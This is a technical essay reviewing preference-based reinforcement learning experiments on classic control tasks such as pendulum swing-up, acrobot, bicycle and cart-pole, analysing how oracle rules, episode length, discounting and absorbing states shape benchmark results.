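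Neither agent has come close to solving the task, but the oracle clearly prefers the second. The learner infers that positions away from the bottom are worth more and can use this to look for bigger swings. A graded cost, one that changes gradually with the state, therefore yields informative comparisons from the first query.

A binary reward would give much less information. CSuite's *Pendulum*, which also starts from the hanging position but never ends, gives a reward of either 0 or 1. If a trajectory earns 1 only near the top, a motionless pendulum and one that swings without getting near the top both get a return of 0, so the oracle can only label them a tie.

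However, a graded cost doesn't always rank failures by how close they are to success. A pendulum that is already spinning and driven by full torque in the direction of its motion passes the top repeatedly, but the cost heavily penalizes its speed, and its return over 60 steps is roughly −500. An oracle using this cost ranks it below the pendulum that never rises above 49 degrees. If the cost contained only the squared angle, the spinning pendulum would score roughly −190 and the swinging one about −433, so the ranking would be reversed.

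It isn't obvious which answer is more useful. When the pendulum spins, the agent visits the states around the top, but it still has to learn to slow down there. An experimenter can compute a few such cases before running anything to see which intermediate behavior the oracle will reward.

Starting states can also distort the answers. Gymnasium starts each episode at a random angle and angular velocity, with the velocity up to 1 in either direction. A trajectory that begins near the top receives small penalties for several steps before the pendulum falls, whatever the policy does. If the other trajectory begins at the bottom, the preference partly reflects luck. Starting both from the same state, as in the 2012 bicycle experiment, removes this problem. Wirth's dissertation reduces it by starting every episode close to the hanging position.

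### The plateau near −1900

Wirth and colleagues ran swing-up for 40 iterations with 60-step episodes. Their utility function used 700 radial basis functions, each strongest at one point in the state space and weaker with distance from it. The learner had to estimate a weight for each function from 41 answers.

The linear program improved fastest at first and reached a plateau at a return of about −1900. All three versions had trouble getting past this plateau but eventually converged above it. The most likely Bayesian sample converged fastest and the Bayesian average slowest.

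The figure of −1900 can't come from Gymnasium's reward, under which the return over 60 steps can't fall below −976. Nor can it come from the reward the dissertation describes for swing-up, which is just the negative squared angle. With angles between −π and π, that return can't fall below −592. Yet the dissertation's own swing-up plots, like the one from 2016, extend down to −4000, and it reports a plateau near −2000.

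The dissertation's time step of 0.0001 seconds may be part of the explanation. At that length, 60 steps would last six milliseconds, during which the pendulum could barely move, so each of the 60 steps must cover many smaller simulation steps. Summing the reward over some of these would put the returns on a larger scale, but this is a guess. The dissertation doesn't give the number of smaller steps, so a replication from the published description can't reproduce the numbers on the axis.

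Because the scale is unknown and neither text describes the motion, it is also hard to tell what the pendulum was doing during the plateau. The policies may have learned to swing it but not to get it to the top or keep it there. As with squares X and Y on the gridworld, comparing two such trajectories would reveal little about states that neither has visited. The choice of features could make this worse, because Wirth and colleagues centred their basis functions on states the agent had already observed. If the pendulum had never been near the top, the learner may have had few features there to weight highly.

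Wirth's explanation of why the task is hard is consistent with this. He writes that parts of the state space can't be reached without a good policy, so only later trajectories carry the information needed to learn their utility. The learner therefore needs informative comparisons to find a good policy but can't get them until its policy is already good.

His experiments with selection rules provide more direct evidence. All four rules reached the plateau quickly, but only query by disagreement and expected belief change got past it quickly. Both select comparisons that would reduce the learner's uncertainty. The two slower rules favour trajectories with a high expected utility, and one of them, which picks the highest, closely resembles the rule used in 2016. The trouble in the 2016 experiment was therefore probably due at least partly to how it chose comparisons, and not only to how it estimated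 the utility.

Unlike in the gridworld, the size of the policy updates also mattered. Results improved as Wirth raised the limit on policy change from 0.1 to 0.2 but worsened at higher limits, and the weakest runs declined first. The optimism bonus that had helped in the gridworld made only a small difference here.

Swing-up is thus the better of the two tasks for testing exploration and the choice of comparisons, provided the experimenter records more than the return. The smallest angle from upright in each trajectory and the number of steps spent near the top are easy to log, and would show whether a learner stuck on a plateau has never reached the top or keeps swinging past it.

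## Acrobot, where few early comparisons carry information

The acrobot has two links that hang from a fixed pivot, with a single motor at the joint between them. As in pendulum swing-up, the agent has to build up energy by swinging, but the reward doesn't measure progress. It is −1 per step until the tip of the lower link rises above a target height, which ends the episode.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth's 2017 dissertation, takes its task parameters from Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook. The state consists of the two joint angles and their angular velocities. The agent chooses a torque of −1, 0 or 1, and the simulator adds noise of up to 0.2 in either direction. Both links have a length and mass of 1. The tip starts two link lengths below the pivot and has to reach a line one link length above it, which is three quarters of the way to the tip's highest possible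 position. An episode lasts at most 500 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 25 seconds.

The motor is so weak that, under the equations of motion, constant full torque can hold the lower link only about 12 degrees from vertical, with the upper link leaning 4 degrees the other way. The dissertation's formula for the acceleration of the second joint appears to contain a misprint, which would affect anyone coding the task from it. The term (d₂/d₁)ω₁ should be (d₂/d₁)d₃, where d₃ collects the gravity and velocity terms for the first joint.

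### Two failures make a tie

The oracle that Wirth and colleagues used in 2016 prefers the trajectory that reached the target height in fewer steps. If neither trajectory reached it, both lasted 500 steps and the result is a tie. A random policy rarely reaches the target in time, so most early comparisons are ties. A tie implies that the two trajectories are equally good, but the 2016 learner's formulas use only strict preferences, so ties don't affect its utility.

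The paper doesn't give the success rate of a random policy. If it were 2%, the probability that a random pair contained at least one success would be 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, and the learner would need 25 random comparisons on average to get its first preference. The probability of at least one success in the 30 trajectories the learner collects in three iterations would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

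The judge doesn't see all 30, however. The four comparisons in those iterations involve at most six different trajectories, and without a preference the learner has no basis for picking the successful one. Its chance of getting a preference in three iterations is therefore closer to 11% than to 45%. All of these figures depend heavily on the assumed success rate:

| Success rate of a random policy | A random pair contains a success | Six trajectories contain a success | Thirty trajectories contain a success |
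|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 2% | 4% | 11% | 45% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% | 96% |

The success rate also depends on details of the simulator. For example, if it holds each action for several time steps, 500 actions cover a longer period, so a random policy has more time to succeed.

### What the first preferences add

Once the learner has a success to compare, the reward is easy to recover. Suppose the reward has two features, one for the tip being low and one for the tip being high but still below the line, with weights l and h. A successful trajectory spends 280 steps low and 20 steps high before crossing, a failed one spends all 500 steps low, and the judge prefers the success. With undiscounted feature sums, the linear program maximises −220l + 20h, so it sets l to −1 and h to 1.

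The true reward is −1 in both regions. Because the learned utility is positive for high positions, the agent can increase it by staying just under the line instead of crossing it. A trajectory that never finishes but spends 200 of its 500 steps in the high region has a learned utility of −100, compared with −260 for the successful one. If the agent produces such a trajectory and the learner queries the judge about it, the judge will still prefer the successful one. Given both answers, the linear program sets both weights to their true value of −1.

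The real learner had 300 features, so two answers would not determine its weights this neatly. The example still shows that the learner has to get the constant right, which it did not have to do on the gridworld.

The discount factor also matters here. With γ = 0.98, the discount weights add up to 50.0 for a 500-step trajectory and 49.9 for a 300-step one. The feature sums therefore barely reflect the early finish, which is the only reason the judge prefers the shorter trajectory. A replication with this judge should use undiscounted sums.

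### Guaranteeing a preference

Wirth and colleagues dealt with the shortage of informative early comparisons by ensuring that every run encountered a preference within its first three iterations. This is a reasonable way to study how a learner uses preferences once it has them, but it removes Acrobot's main difficulty, which is getting those first preferences.

At a success rate of 2%, the guarantee would strongly affect the results. Fifteen iterations involve at most 18 different trajectories, so if the policy stayed random until the first preference, about 70% of runs without the guarantee would end with no preferences. The median of ten such runs would then most likely describe a learner that never received usable feedback.

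The researchers don't explain how they provided the guarantee. If they restarted runs that had produced only ties, the learner gets no false information from the accepted runs, but the published counts leave out the discarded work. At a success rate of 2%, each accepted run would require about eight discarded attempts and 230 extra trajectories, more than the 150 collected in the run itself. If they inserted a successful trajectory, they gave the learner a demonstration of the task. If they checked which trajectories had succeeded before choosing which to compare, they used information that only the oracle should have.

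The guarantee also limits what the experiment can show about exploration. Wirth and colleagues conclude that random exploration is enough if the learner can control how quickly it moves from exploring to exploiting, and that complex directed exploration methods, which seek out informative behaviour, may be unnecessary. On the acrobot, their result supports this only for learning after the first preference. It provides no evidence that random exploration finds a first success in a reasonable number of trials.

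### The comparison with EPMC

After 15 iterations and 16 comparisons, the median policy had a return of −211.3, so it reached the target in about 211 steps. The researchers report −385.2 for EPMC, an earlier algorithm, under what they describe as the same setup. They ran only the linear-programming version of their own learner, so the acrobot results don't show whether a Bayesian estimate would have done better or worse.

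*EPMC* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) introduced every-visit preference Monte Carlo. The algorithm uses preferences between whole trajectories to estimate how much better one action is than another in the same state, without estimating a utility for each state. Wirth and Fürnkranz tested it on mountain car, an inverted pendulum and the acrobot. It did better than a closely related algorithm that used probabilities to assign credit to intermediate states. It converged somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that learns from the numeric reward, but found policies that were almost as good or better.

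Wirth's dissertation describes both ways of assigning credit and calls both EPMC. In each iteration, the algorithm runs n trajectories from one starting state and asks the judge to compare every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. It then looks for states that two trajectories share but in which the agent chose different actions. If the trajectories share K states, the probabilistic version estimates the probability that the action from the preferred trajectory was better as

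(K + 1) / (2K).

With one shared state, this is 100%, since nothing else could explain the preference. It falls to 55% with 10 shared states and 50.5% with 100, so a preference between two long, similar trajectories has almost no effect on any single action.

The numeric version assumes that every step has roughly the same reward, so a difference in return is mainly a difference in length. This holds exactly for the acrobot. In the dissertation's experiments, which used 100 runs per setting, the numeric version converged on the acrobot with one comparison per iteration, while the probabilistic version needed 45. Many of those 45 may have been ties. If one of ten trajectories succeeds, only the nine pairs that include it yield a preference.

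Part of the gap between −211.3 and −385.2 probably comes from how the algorithms represent the task. In the dissertation, EPMC divides the state space into 10,000 cells and learns nothing about one cell from its neighbours, so sixteen answers can't fill in much of the table. The 2016 learner used 300 overlapping features and a Gaussian process policy, both of which generalise between similar states. The revised learner in Wirth's dissertation needed up to a dozen comparisons on the acrobot where EPMC needed hundreds, and Wirth attributes part of that improvement to the Gaussian process.

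The published comparison also leaves open whether the EPMC runs were guaranteed an early preference too. If they were not, some of the difference reflects the time EPMC spent on ties. The figures are therefore good evidence that the 2016 system as a whole learned faster from few answers, but weak evidence about which part was responsible.

The revised learner's results suggest that finding a first success isn't the only difficulty. At every limit on policy change that Wirth tried, the learner approached a good policy quickly but had trouble improving it further, especially in its weaker runs. The four rules for selecting comparisons produced only minor differences. Wirth concludes that the utility is hard to approximate in this task. In describing these runs, he doesn't say whether he again guaranteed an early preference, so they don't show how well the selection rules work without one.

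### Another acrobot, learned from 25 random queries

Wilson and colleagues also used an acrobot in 2012, and their learner found the target policy with only 25 randomly chosen comparisons. Active selection could hardly improve on this. Their goal was to balance the acrobot in a handstand, which is if anything harder than getting the tip across a line once.

The comparisons, however, used segments of only 10 steps. As on the bicycle, the two segments shared a start, and the judge preferred the one closer to a hand-designed policy. The judge could therefore favour a segment for a slightly better push in the middle of a swing, even if the acrobot was far from a handstand. Exact ties would be very rare under this rule. The 25 comparisons contain 500 steps of behaviour in total, no more than a single failed trajectory in the 2016 experiment.

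The learner also had less to learn. It directly estimated 12 policy weights, one for each pairing of the four state variables with the three torques, whereas the 2016 learner had to estimate 300 utility weights and then find a policy.

The experiments differ in too many ways to measure the effect of each, but some changes clearly would not have helped on their own. Starting both trajectories from the same state would change nothing in the 2016 setup, because the dissertation specifies that every trajectory already starts from the same hanging position. Shorter segments would make informative comparisons rarer. Suppose 2 out of 100 random trajectories succeed, each after 300 steps. Cutting all 100 trajectories into 10-step segments gives 4,960 segments, only two of which contain the moment of success. A random pair of segments would include one of them less than 0.1% of the time, while a random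 pair of whole trajectories would include a success 4% of the time.

A judge that measured progress would have helped even with whole trajectories from the hanging position, since almost any such measure distinguishes between two failures. The shortage of preferences therefore depends on the judge as well as the acrobot. It arises when success is rare and the judge recognises only success, and the form of the query can reduce or worsen it.

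### Mountain car and policies that look alike

Comparisons can also be uninformative without being ties. Wilson and colleagues used the same kind of judge and 10-step segments on mountain car as on the acrobot, yet mountain car was the task where random selection needed more than 500 comparisons to match 50 well-chosen ones.

The researchers found that many of the randomly chosen segments were hard to tell apart and that later comparisons resembled earlier ones. They attribute this to "plateaus" in the policy space, large regions in which different weights produce nearly identical behaviour. Two policies drawn at random often come from the same plateau.

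A comparison carries little information when the two segments are almost equally close to the target behaviour. The judge is modelled as answering correctly with probability Φ(f/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, f is how much closer one segment is to the target behaviour than the other, and σ is the judge's noise level, set to 1. The judge is right 98% of the time when f is 2, but only 54% of the time when f is 0.1. At 0.1, the judge would have to answer the same question about 400 times before the majority answer had a 95% chance of being right.

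Active selection can work well because it lets the learner search for policies that behave differently before querying the judge, but it is much less useful on the acrobot when the judge counts steps. Two failed trajectories can look completely different and still tie, so a rule that picks the most dissimilar pair may pick two failures. Until the agent has succeeded at least once, no selection rule can find a pair that yields a preference.

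### Remedies and their effects on the test

The most direct remedy is a graded judge, which could keep the step count for successful trajectories and break ties between failures by the greatest height the tip reached. This provides preferences from the start. But the greatest height isn't a sum over steps, so a learner with an additive utility, like the one from 2016, can't represent the rule exactly. Average height is such a sum, but it favours an arm that stays moderately high over one that swings widely, so it may reward the wrong kind of failure. Either choice builds some knowledge of the solution into the judge, and the test no longer measures how well the learner performs when only success counts.

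Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy but is of limited use here. Without discounting, the added rewards sum to the difference between the potentials of the last and first states. If the potential is the height of the tip, the judge ranks two failures by the tip's height at step 500, which is a poor measure of how well the agent was swinging.

Starting some pairs partway through a swing makes successes more common without changing the judge. In the dissertation's mountain car experiments, EPMC similarly draws a random starting state from the whole state space in each iteration and runs all of that iteration's trajectories from it. Even the probabilistic version converged there with one comparison per iteration, though mountain car also has only 100 cells instead of 10,000. Varied starts expose the agent to situations it hasn't learned to reach. The final score should still come from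 episodes that start in the hanging position, or the test will overstate what the agent can do.

Comparing segments makes credit assignment easier than comparing 500-step trajectories, because the judge can single out a particular stretch of good or bad behaviour. On this task, segments are useful only with a graded judge. If the judge has access to a good policy, using segments also makes the benchmark a test of how efficiently the learner can recover that policy, leaving little to discover by exploration.

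Seeding each run with a successful trajectory leaves the task and judge unchanged. This suits experiments on how learners use their first few preferences, provided that every learner receives the same seed trajectories. Otherwise, one learner may start from a 150-step success and another from a 480-step one. Reporting the share of unseeded runs that find a success would show how much the seed contributes.

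Unsupervised exploration before the first comparison, as in PB², avoids showing the learner a solution. On the acrobot, an artificial reward for reaching rarely visited states should encourage fast, high swings, because a random policy rarely produces them, and some of these swings may cross the line. None of the acrobot experiments described here tried this. Exploration uses no comparisons but may take many simulated steps, so a fair test has to count those steps and give every learner the same exploration data. If only one learner explores first, its advantage may come entirely from having found the target height before the first comparison.

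## Choosing the rule that simulates preferences

On the acrobot, the oracle's rule determines whether two failed trajectories produce a preference or a tie. The rule matters on the other tasks too, because it determines what the judge has to know and can make a task so easy that even a weak learner scores well. These effects occur even when the judge makes no mistakes, so it is simplest to start with error-free rules.

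### Return, step count and closeness to a target

The return rule adds up the true rewards and prefers τ₁ to τ₂ if R(τ₁) > R(τ₂), where

R(τ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ).

In 2016, Wirth and colleagues used this rule on every task except the acrobot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to segments of one or two seconds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

The step-count rule uses only T(τ), the number of steps before the episode ends. If the agent has to reach a goal, as in the acrobot task, the oracle prefers τ₁ when T(τ₁) < T(τ₂). If the agent has to keep something balanced, the oracle prefers τ₁ when T(τ₁) > T(τ₂).

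The closeness rule comes from Wilson and colleagues. Their oracle has a target policy that the learner never sees, and it scores each trajectory by its distance from what that policy would have done:

d(τ) = E[Σₜ (‖sₜ − s*ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a*ₜ‖)].

Here s*ₜ and a*ₜ are the states and actions that the target policy produces from the same starting state, and E is the average over that policy's random outcomes. In the error-free version, the trajectory with the smaller d is always preferred.

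The return rule assumes a judge who knows the reward of every step, including parts that an observer can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from their simulated robot tasks because people watching a video cannot see torque. Gymnasium's pendulum has a similar term, 0.001u², but it is at most 0.004 per step. Over 60 steps it adds up to at most 0.24, so it can change the oracle's answer only if the two returns would otherwise differ by no more than that.

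The step-count rule takes far less knowledge to apply, because a person would only need to time each episode and know whether an early ending was good or bad.

The closeness rule needs no reward, but the judge must already have a policy that solves the task and a way to run that policy from any starting state. Wilson and colleagues describe their hand-designed targets as near optimal. They used the true reward only to score the learner. The learner does best under this rule by copying the target, because the judge marks down any departure from it, including an improvement.

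An oracle that prefers whichever trajectory is closer to the target can also prefer the worse one. Suppose a target policy always starts an acrobot swinging to the left. If the acrobot starts out hanging perfectly still and there is no noise, the mirror-image swing to the right is just as good. But every angle, velocity and torque in it has the opposite sign, so it is exactly twice as far from the target as an acrobot that never moves, and the oracle prefers the motionless acrobot.

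The units of the variables also matter. On the bicycle, the torque on the handlebars is −1, 0 or 1, while the tilt of a falling bicycle is only 0.21 radians. If the vectors contain these raw values, steering the wrong way for one step adds 2 to the distance, about as much as spending nine or ten steps at the falling angle instead of upright. Leaning the wrong way adds at most 0.04. Experimenters who use this rule should scale the variables first, or the simulated preferences will depend mostly on steering.

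Another limitation of the 2012 experiments, which Christiano and colleagues point out, is that the simulated feedback came from the same Bayesian model that the learner used to interpret it. The learner therefore had the correct form of the judge's rule from the start and had to find only the target policy. With a human judge, it would not have that form in advance.

The return rule and the step-count rule coincide when every step has the same reward c, because the return is then c times the number of steps. A reward of −1 per step, as on the acrobot, favours short episodes, and the usual cart-pole reward of +1 per step favours long ones. The rules diverge when the reward depends on the state, as it does on the bicycle. On the gridworld, where all episodes last 300 steps, the step-count rule would produce only ties.

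### When the oracle and the learner count differently

Wirth and colleagues used an undiscounted oracle, but their learner used a γ of 0.98. This mismatch is easy to measure on the acrobot, where the oracle compared step counts, as in *EPMC*.

Suppose one trajectory reaches the target height at step 450 and another at step 480. The difference is 30 for the oracle. For a learner that already has the correct reward of −1 per step, it is

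(0.98⁴⁵⁰ − 0.98⁴⁸⁰) / 0.02 ≈ 0.0026.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.0026 gives the faster trajectory a 50.06% chance of being preferred, so the learner treats the two trajectories as almost equally likely to be preferred, even though the faster one is clearly better. Raising that chance to 73% would take a penalty of about 390 per step instead of 1.

The linear program has a different problem. An early 30-step difference, between finishing at step 50 and at step 80, adds 8.3 to its sum of utility gaps, more than 3,000 times as much as the late pair. An untrained agent is most likely to produce slow successes, so the first preferences would have the least influence on the weights.

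With a constant reward, discounting shrinks the gap but never reverses it, because each extra step still lowers the return slightly. If the reward varies between states, discounting can also change the order, as it did for squares X and Y on the gridworld.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suspect that learning works best when the learner uses the same discount factor as the judge. If the factors differ, the learner still searches for a reward that explains the judge's answers, but there may be no reward that leads to the judge's optimal policies under the learner's discount factor. They call this guidance speculative. They are also sceptical of modelling human judges with exponential discounting, since psychologists and economists have found that people generally don't discount that way. Christiano and colleagues left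 discounting out of their preference formula, which amounts to assuming that the judge doesn't care when something happens within a clip.

A program has no such psychology, so an experimenter can give the learner the oracle's discount factor, which is γ = 1 for the oracles on these tasks.

The algorithm that improves the policy may need its own discount factor, which should be a separate setting. Knox and colleagues used 0.999 when computing policies for tasks they otherwise treated as undiscounted, because without discounting, a policy that never finishes would have a return of minus infinity. At 0.999, the returns for finishing at step 450 and step 480 still differ by about 19.

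### How a fall can win a comparison

The return rule can rank episodes incorrectly when they end early. Suppose one bicycle stays up for all 50 steps of an episode but wobbles enough to receive a reward of −0.10 per step, for a return of −5.0. Another wobbles slightly more, receives −0.15 per step, and falls after 10 steps. Its return is −1.5, so the oracle prefers the episode in which the bicycle falls.

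A penalty for falling corrects this only if it is larger than 3.5. The step-count rule needs no penalty, because 50 steps are more than 10. However, it scores a steady ride and a shaky one the same if both last the full episode.

The penalty for falling must grow with the horizon. If the reward at each step is minus the tilt in radians, a bicycle that averages one degree of tilt for 30,000 steps has a return of about −524. An uncorrected bicycle that falls at about step 148, as in the earlier example, has a return of about −10. Even with a penalty of 100, the fall scores higher by more than 400. Wilson and colleagues use a reward of this form but don't give the amounts. Their oracle ignored the reward, so this error didn't affect their preferences, but it may have affected their final scores.

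Averaging can cause the same reversal. The bicycle utility of Akrour and colleagues is one minus the squared tilt, averaged over the whole demonstration. A bicycle that starts 0.04 degrees off vertical and gets no correction falls after about 300 steps. It is almost upright for most of that time, so its average over those steps is 0.9966. A bicycle that stays up for five minutes with a constant tilt of 4 degrees averages only 0.9951, so it ranks lower. If the average is instead taken over the full 30,000 steps, the fallen bicycle scores about 0.01 and ranks far below the other. The definition fits both calculations, so anyone replicating the work has to choose one.

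These reversals are easy to detect before training. The experimenter can generate a few trajectories that fail at different times and a few that succeed clumsily, and check that the oracle ranks them sensibly.

### Episode length as a giveaway

The step-count rule avoids the reversal, but a learner can reproduce its preferences without discovering which states are good. If the oracle prefers fewer steps, a constant utility of −1 per step ranks trajectories exactly as the oracle does. If the oracle prefers more steps, a constant utility of +1 does the same. The learner only has to find the sign of the constant, which a single error-free preference can supply.

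A constant reward can train a competent agent when the rule for ending episodes reflects the goal. On cart-pole, the agent receives +1 per step regardless of the pole's angle. It learns to keep the pole upright because the episode ends when the pole falls, and it then receives no more reward. The environment's designers therefore specified most of the task when they chose to end the episode at a fall.

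Christiano and colleagues found that termination conditions in their own tasks "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable", and they removed all episodes of variable length.

Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, provides more evidence. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied methods of this kind in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. These methods train a network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and reward the agent for steps that look like the expert's. One common formula for this reward is never negative, so the agent benefits from prolonging the episode whatever the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to tell whether a good policy is due to the learned reward. Another formula is never positive, which pushes the agent to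 end the episode. They report that a built-in preference of this kind can lead to good results even without expert demonstrations.

The wrong sign is just as powerful. In their example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A trained discriminator gives rewards of 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second and about 0 for going back from state 2 to state 1. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns

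0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77.

An agent that goes back once and then repeats the route earns

0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06.

The detour has a higher return because the agent collects the first reward twice, even though the discriminator gives the backward step no reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the incentive towards longer episodes survival bias and the incentive towards shorter ones termination bias.

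On the acrobot, the true reward is the constant −1, so a learner with a single weight would recover it from its first preference. The 2016 learner had 300 weights and therefore more room for error, but that added difficulty came from the learner's flexibility rather than from the reward. Its final score of −211 doesn't show that it can recover a reward more complicated than a constant.

### Two answers on cart-pole

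The cart-pole experiment of Akrour and colleagues is the clearest case to check. The state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the agent chooses among three actions. Nine Gaussian features cover the state space. The oracle prefers the longer demonstration, up to a maximum of 3,000 steps, and sometimes errs. Over 48 runs, the learner needed an average of two interactions to solve the task.

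This is what one would expect if length alone reveals the preference. The learner can infer from the first comparison that longer is better, and its planning algorithm can then work out how to last longer, using a model estimated from 33,000 recorded transitions. The result was also the same at every level of judge error tested, whereas on the gridworld a less reliable judge slowed learning. A task that requires only one coarse distinction should be insensitive to such noise.

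Their plot of the learned weights seems to contradict this explanation. The feature closest to the balanced position had the highest weight, so the learner had learned more than a constant. It appears to have learned where the pole should be.

But a judge who only counts steps can produce such a peak. Before the first answer, the learner considers all directions of the weight vector equally likely. After one preference, its average weight vector points, by symmetry, in the direction of the difference between the two feature sums. Suppose the shorter trajectory lasts 20 steps and the longer one 60, with the time divided as follows (ignoring discounting and the overlap between features):

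| | Upright | Leaning | Nearly fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer trajectory | 40 | 14 | 6 |
| Shorter trajectory | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Difference | 32 | 7 | 1 |

The learned weights are in the ratio 32 : 7 : 1. The judge scored every step equally, but the weights peak at the upright position because a pole that stays up longer spends most of the extra time near upright.

The peak is still useful because an agent with these weights would try to hold the pole upright even if the episode continued after a fall, which a constant reward could never teach it. The learner therefore acquired more than a sign, but it is unclear whether it needed to. A planner given +1 for every step and the same 33,000 transitions would probably have balanced the pole without any comparisons, since ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms routinely solve cart-pole with that reward. Akrour and colleagues don't report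 such a run. Without it, two interactions are good evidence that the learner uses its first answers sensibly, but weak evidence that it can find out what a judge wants.

The same doubt applies to their comparison with Wilson and colleagues, who needed about 15 queries to keep the pole up for more than 1,400 steps. Wilson and colleagues' 2012 oracle applied the closeness rule to 20-step segments, so it didn't reward length. Their cart-pole task also had four state variables and ended an episode if the cart left its track. The gap between 2 and 15 queries therefore reflects differences in the oracle and the task as well as the algorithm.

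### Episodes of fixed length

The simplest way to keep episode length from revealing which behaviour is preferred is to make all episodes equally long. Christiano and colleagues did this in their robot tasks by replacing each termination with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons. In most of their Atari games, they also hid the end of the episode from the agent and had the synthetic oracle penalise that ending.

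In the bicycle task, the experimenter could hold the fallen bicycle in its final state until step 50 and keep applying the tilt penalty. The bicycle that fell after 10 steps then loses at least 0.21 on each of the remaining 40, so its return drops from −1.5 to −9.9 or lower. The bicycle that stayed up still has a return of −5.0 and now ranks higher without a special penalty for falling.

Although all episodes now have the same length, the oracle can still rank trajectories by counting the steps before the fall. The ranking is the same as before, but a constant utility no longer reproduces it, so the learner has to find out which states count as fallen.

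Tasks that end in success need more thought. If the acrobot continues after crossing the line, the experimenter has to decide whether it should stay above it. Rewarding every step above the line makes the task more like a handstand. Freezing the acrobot once it succeeds, with a reward of 0 for the remaining steps, preserves the original goal. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who force a fixed horizon to explain how it biases which policies are optimal.

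### Absorbing states

Freezing is a simple form of absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. Its main use in preference learning is to determine the constant.

Many learners compare segments of equal length cut from episodes that can end early. As in the corridor example, these comparisons cannot reveal a constant c added to the reward of every step, but c can change what the agent does. With the bicycle's rewards, surviving 50 steps is worth −5.0 + 50c and falling after 10 is worth −1.5 + 10c, so survival is better only if c is greater than 0.0875. A learner with c = 0 and another with c = 0.1 could both fit every preference perfectly, but only the second would try to stay up.

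In practice, some detail of the learner sets the constant. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero. Knox and colleagues list other choices with a similar effect, such as limiting the range of the network's output, and object that the papers don't discuss the assumptions behind these choices. An average of zero happens to help on the bicycle task. The average cost over the 60 steps in the example is 0.108, so rescaling adds 0.108 to the reward at each step, enough to make survival the better option. On a task such as the acrobot, where the true reward is −1 everywhere, the same rescaling makes every reward zero and gives the agent no reason to finish.

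Knox and colleagues propose fixing the reward of the absorbing state at 0 and including segments that run past the end of the episode. Suppose two segments on the acrobot each last 10 steps, but one reaches the target after 6 and spends the last 4 in the absorbing state. If the learned reward is c for each step before the absorbing state, their learned utilities are 6c and 10c. The oracle prefers the segment that reached the target, so c must be negative.

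In tests on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with simulated preferences, a learner that assumed the return rule did worse when the dataset contained no segments that ended early. Performance also dropped severely with human preferences. The remedy of including such segments adds an assumption that isn't in the preferences, namely that the judge assigns no value to the time after the episode. A person might value that time, for example if a robot that finishes early can start on another job. For an oracle that adds up rewards, the assumption is true by construction.

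Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the learner estimate the absorbing state's reward. They add an indicator to the state that is 1 after the end of the episode and 0 before. If the learned reward for that state is rₐ, then the last real step is worth

r(s_T, a_T) + γrₐ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 times rₐ, so even a small error in rₐ strongly affects whether the agent learns to finish. Using this formula directly was much less stable in their experiments than treating the absorbing state as an ordinary state that the agent visits repeatedly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the method turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code around the environment.

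One absorbing state is not enough if an episode can end either well or badly, as *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues. This problem does not arise in bicycle balancing, where every early ending is a fall. But in the older task of riding to a goal, an episode could end with a fall or an arrival, and a single value for both would make the agent seek or avoid them equally. Giving each kind of ending its own indicator should solve this.

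An absorbing state still gives away the outcome and makes the sign of the reward easier to learn, which is desirable when the aim is a working agent. If the aim is to test whether a learner can recover a reward that depends on the state, fixed-length episodes are better, provided the learner has to infer the outcome from the states.

### Baselines with uninformative rewards

An experimenter can measure how much the environment alone contributes to the score by training the same agent without preferences, once with a reward of +1 per step and once with −1. If either agent does about as well as the preference learner, the score is not evidence that the learner recovered more than a constant reward.

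Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) report in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that earlier work found a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often enough to imitate a policy on standard benchmarks. They ran a similar check in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting, by replacing every reward in the data with zero or a constant. On many benchmarks, the resulting policies matched or outperformed those trained on the true rewards.

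The cause there was mostly different from the one on cart-pole. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), tests four offline algorithms and explains that many such algorithms behave much like simply copying the data. If the dataset contains only expert behaviour, copying it works and the reward is irrelevant. On datasets with random behaviour or several tasks, a constant reward made the policies significantly worse. Shin and colleagues recommend these latter datasets for testing reward learning.

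Their results don't show which classic control tasks a constant reward can solve, but the same check applies to these tasks. When an agent learns by acting, the check should include both a positive and a negative constant, because which one helps depends on the task. On the fixed-length gridworld, neither helps because every policy earns the same total. On the acrobot, −1 is the true reward, so a preference learner can hardly be expected to beat this baseline, and the comparison shows only how close it comes.

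In a test with random labels, the learner runs and selects queries as usual, but a coin toss decides each answer. Any improvement must then come from the rest of the system, such as its exploration, its features or a built-in tendency towards positive rewards.

On a task where the learner only needs to get a sign right, training on random labels should succeed in about half the runs, if nothing else in the learner favours either sign. The results would split into successes and failures, and the median could land in either group or between them. Plotting every run shows the split. A success rate of 80% with real labels would then be only about 30 percentage points better than with random ones.

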